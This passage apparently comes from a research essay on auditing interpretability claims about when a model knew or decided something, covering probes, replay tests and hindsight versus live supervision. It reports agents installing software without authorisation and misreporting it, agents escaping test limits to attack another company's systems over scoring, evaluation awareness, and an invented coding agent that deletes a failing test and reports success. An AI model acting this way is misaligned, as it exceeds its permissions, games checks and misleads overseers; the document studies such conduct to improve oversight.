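| What has the model learned to do? | Everything | Tests of its behaviour in new cases |
| Did the model know this at token $t$? | Tokens up to $t$, and layers up to the one in the claim | Comparison with an explainer that sees only the text |
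| Had the model decided by token $t$? | The same | New continuations from $t$, and an intervention |
| Could we have stopped it at token $t$? | Tokens up to $t$, at any layer | A threshold fixed in advance, and a rerun with the intervention |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure evaluation awareness by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of a response and flagging the whole transcript if any description mentions a test. This can support the claim that the model suspected a test at some point, but it doesn't show that the suspicion came before a particular decision.

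The researchers considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They preferred descriptions of activations, partly because a later question lets the model combine clues it had not combined at the time. This is a good reason to distrust any account a model gives after the event. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation and tried to gain more privileges. Unprompted, the agent reported a technical failure caused by a missing component, but in a structured debriefing its account came much closer to describing a policy violation. The study recommends structured questions for such investigations, and they may well produce fuller reports, but neither account shows what the agent represented when it acted.

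### Judging motive after an incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the intended limits of a test and attacked another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, had to judge the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on another model to analyse them. For 100 agents, that model listed the apparent reasons for joining the attack. Nearly all of these agents had expressed interest in how their test was scored.

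The agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, which makes it better evidence than a later confession. If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes the action, that statement was already in its input when it acted. This is strong evidence that the agent knew the action was outside its task. It is weaker evidence of motive, because the reason an agent writes down may not be what produced the action. METR says that it did not have time to check the list of motives carefully, and that the analysing model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

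An analysing model that reads a whole transcript may also explain an agent's first decision by aims the agent formed only later. Investigators could prevent this by ending each transcript at the moment the agent joined. To test a motive, they could then rerun the agent from that point with the scoring rules supplied and see whether it still joined. METR could not run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models they study.

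### "We could have stopped it here"

A mistake is easier to find for someone who knows how the story ends. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much this helps. Their agents handled refunds, stock and emails for a simulated online shop. After a failure, another model read the complete transcript and proposed one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a placebo. With $Y_j = 1$ if run $j$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, the score is

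$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

The placebo matters because agents often recover by chance. Failed runs restarted at a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, a model proposed changing a refund amount to repair the run. None of the five runs with that correction succeeded, but three of the five placebo runs did.

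Four models also supervised the same 62 failing runs live. They could replace one action just before it became irreversible, without being told whether the run would fail. For three of the models, the live score did not differ clearly from the score with hindsight. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points with hindsight but only 30.6 live. The limit on where a live supervisor could act doesn't easily explain the drop, because most of the model's hindsight repairs were at steps where live action was also possible. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake afterward.

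This is one simulated shop, and only one of the four models did significantly worse, but it shows that a model that diagnoses a failure well afterward would not necessarily have prevented it. Auditors who claim that a failure could have been stopped at a certain point should therefore test a supervisor that sees only what had happened up to that point. They should also count false alarms. On 25 runs that were going to succeed, the five supervisors in the live test (these four and one more) each intervened between one and eight times.

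### A procedure for claims about a moment

The evidence supports seven requirements for any claim about what a model knew or had decided at a given point:

1. State the layer, the token and the claim before running the test. The claim should specify whether the information was present, whether the model used it, or whether the model had reached a decision.
2. List everything the explainer read, and say what text determined its training labels and feature names.
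3. Recompute the explanation from the prefix alone.
4. Keep the prefix, swap the suffix and recompute. If the explainer reads several layers, also hold the earlier layers fixed and change the later ones.
5. Compare the explainer with one that sees only the text.
6. Intervene on the state before claiming that the model used it, and sample new continuations before claiming that it had decided.
7. Report how much accuracy the explainer loses under these restrictions, along with its false alarms.

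Some of these requirements come from published proposals. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recommends that researchers register their hypotheses first, treat features as candidates until an intervention confirms them, repeat the tests on changed prompts, and report error rates. Two other papers support the comparison with text alone. *Pando* (2026) warns that a test can credit a tool for reading a model's internals when ordinary questions would have revealed the same thing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores each tool by how much better a predictor does with it than without it.

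The other requirements are inferences. The prefix and suffix tests follow from the order in which a model computes. The list of inputs and labels and the comparison of accuracy with and without later information both follow from the failures of crosscoders, two-way probes and feature names. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on researchers to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing, which suggests that the field has no agreed standard yet.

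### One finding, step by step

In this invented example, a coding agent has to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The agent opens the test file at token 400, fails three times to repair the program, deletes the failing test at token 900 and reports success. A two-way probe gives token 400 a score of 0.93 for "will delete a test". The draft audit contains the sentence "The model had already decided to cheat when it opened the test file."

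The auditor should state the explanation as two separate claims about layer 20 at token 400. One is that the model's state there contained a plan to delete the test. The other is that the model had settled on that plan.

The audit should require a list of the probe's inputs and labels. The probe reads layer 20 at every token of the finished transcript. Its builder labelled all the tokens in each training transcript by whether the agent eventually deleted a test. Both the input and the labels therefore contain information from later text.

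The auditor should recompute the probe's score from the prefix alone. Removing everything after token 400 lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.41. Part of the drop could occur because the probe was never trained on incomplete transcripts, so the auditor trains a second probe that cannot attend to later tokens. This probe gives a score of 0.38.

The audit should include a suffix swap. The auditor restores the files to their state at token 400 and has the model continue from there 200 times. The model deletes the test in 72 runs. The original probe gives token 400 an average score of 0.90 in those runs and 0.12 in the other 128, although the model's state at that token is identical in all 200. The backward-looking probe gives 0.38 every time. So the original probe's score of 0.93 came mostly from what happened after token 400.

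A safety audit should compare the backward-looking probe with a small classifier that receives the same labels and the text up to token 400, but no activations. On new transcripts, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.77 and the probe has 0.79. The activations add little to what the text already suggests, for example that the test looks impossible to pass. The model may still have had a plan, but the probe is no longer good evidence of one.

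The model deleted the test in only 36% of the 200 continuations, so deletion was not yet settled. The auditor intervenes by removing the probe's direction at token 400, which changes the rate to 34%, a difference within chance. The auditor then tries token 870, just after the third failed repair. Without intervention, 88% of continuations from there delete the test. Removing the direction lowers the rate to 45%, while removing a random direction of the same size leaves it at 87%.

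An audit should report how much accuracy the backward-looking probe loses compared with the two-way probe. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts, the two-way probe detects 96% of the transcripts with a deleted test, but only once they are finished. The backward-looking probe detects 90% by the end of the transcript, but only 15% by token 400.

The auditor can write: "When the model opened the test file, it had about a 36% chance of deleting the test. After the third failed repair the chance was 88%, and the model's state at that point contributed to the deletion." The backward-looking probe first passes its threshold at token 880, 20 tokens before the deletion. To claim that an alarm at token 880 would have prevented the harm, the auditor would still have to block the deletion and let the agent continue, because the agent might find another way to fake success.

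### Errors in testing the tools

Passing such a procedure means little if its tests are faulty. Haklay and colleagues compared their interpretability agent's descriptions of model parts with those that human researchers had published for six tasks. The agent seemed competitive, but the published descriptions were not always right. Researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 other passages, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

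Scoring only the final description also hides how the agent arrived at it. Haklay and colleagues' agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls for each part it studied, but it did about as well as a model that answered in a single pass from one fixed batch of results. So a long record of experiments is not evidence that the experiments determined the conclusion. The researchers propose a test that needs no human answers and checks whether parts described as having the same role can replace one another.

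Auditing games have similar problems. Earlier researchers found that an agent with a sparse autoencoder could solve the 2025 game only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text. Researchers also implant the behaviours in these games by narrow training, and *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on them would also succeed on behaviours that arise naturally.

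Interventions can mislead too. Munigety studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence and found features that responded very strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen were removed at once. The features that responded most selectively tended to have less effect on the answer. When the prompts changed, features could keep firing as before but have less effect. The study covered only one small model and one task, but an auditor should still repeat an intervention on reworded prompts and remove features in combination.

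### Costs, and the case for searching with hindsight

The procedure is expensive because sampling 200 continuations of a long task costs about as much as running the task 200 times, and each run needs a restored environment. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days without running the main model. Causally ordered tools can also be worse at describing a finished computation, since they have needed much larger dictionaries to match an acausal crosscoder.

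The requirements would reject useful methods if they applied to every use of every tool. In the 2025 game, the natural language autoencoder may have drawn on its own knowledge instead of the activation. That would be a serious fault in evidence about a single token, but the autoencoder still helped to find the hidden aim. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Those examples confirmed the lead, regardless of what information the descriptions had drawn on.

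Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor can also be too strict a test, because a strong predictor may match the probe simply by making the same correct inference as the model. An intervention is more informative in such cases.

A search should use whatever methods find the most problems, including acausal crosscoders, two-way probes and traces from the outcome. A false lead wastes some of an investigator's time, but a missed one may leave a dangerous habit in a released model. The full procedure is justified for the few findings that become claims about what a model knew or intended, since a developer may retrain or withhold a model because of them. If an auditor cannot run the model, or lacks the resources for the reruns, they can still report what happened and what the transcript contained at each point, without saying when the model made its decision.
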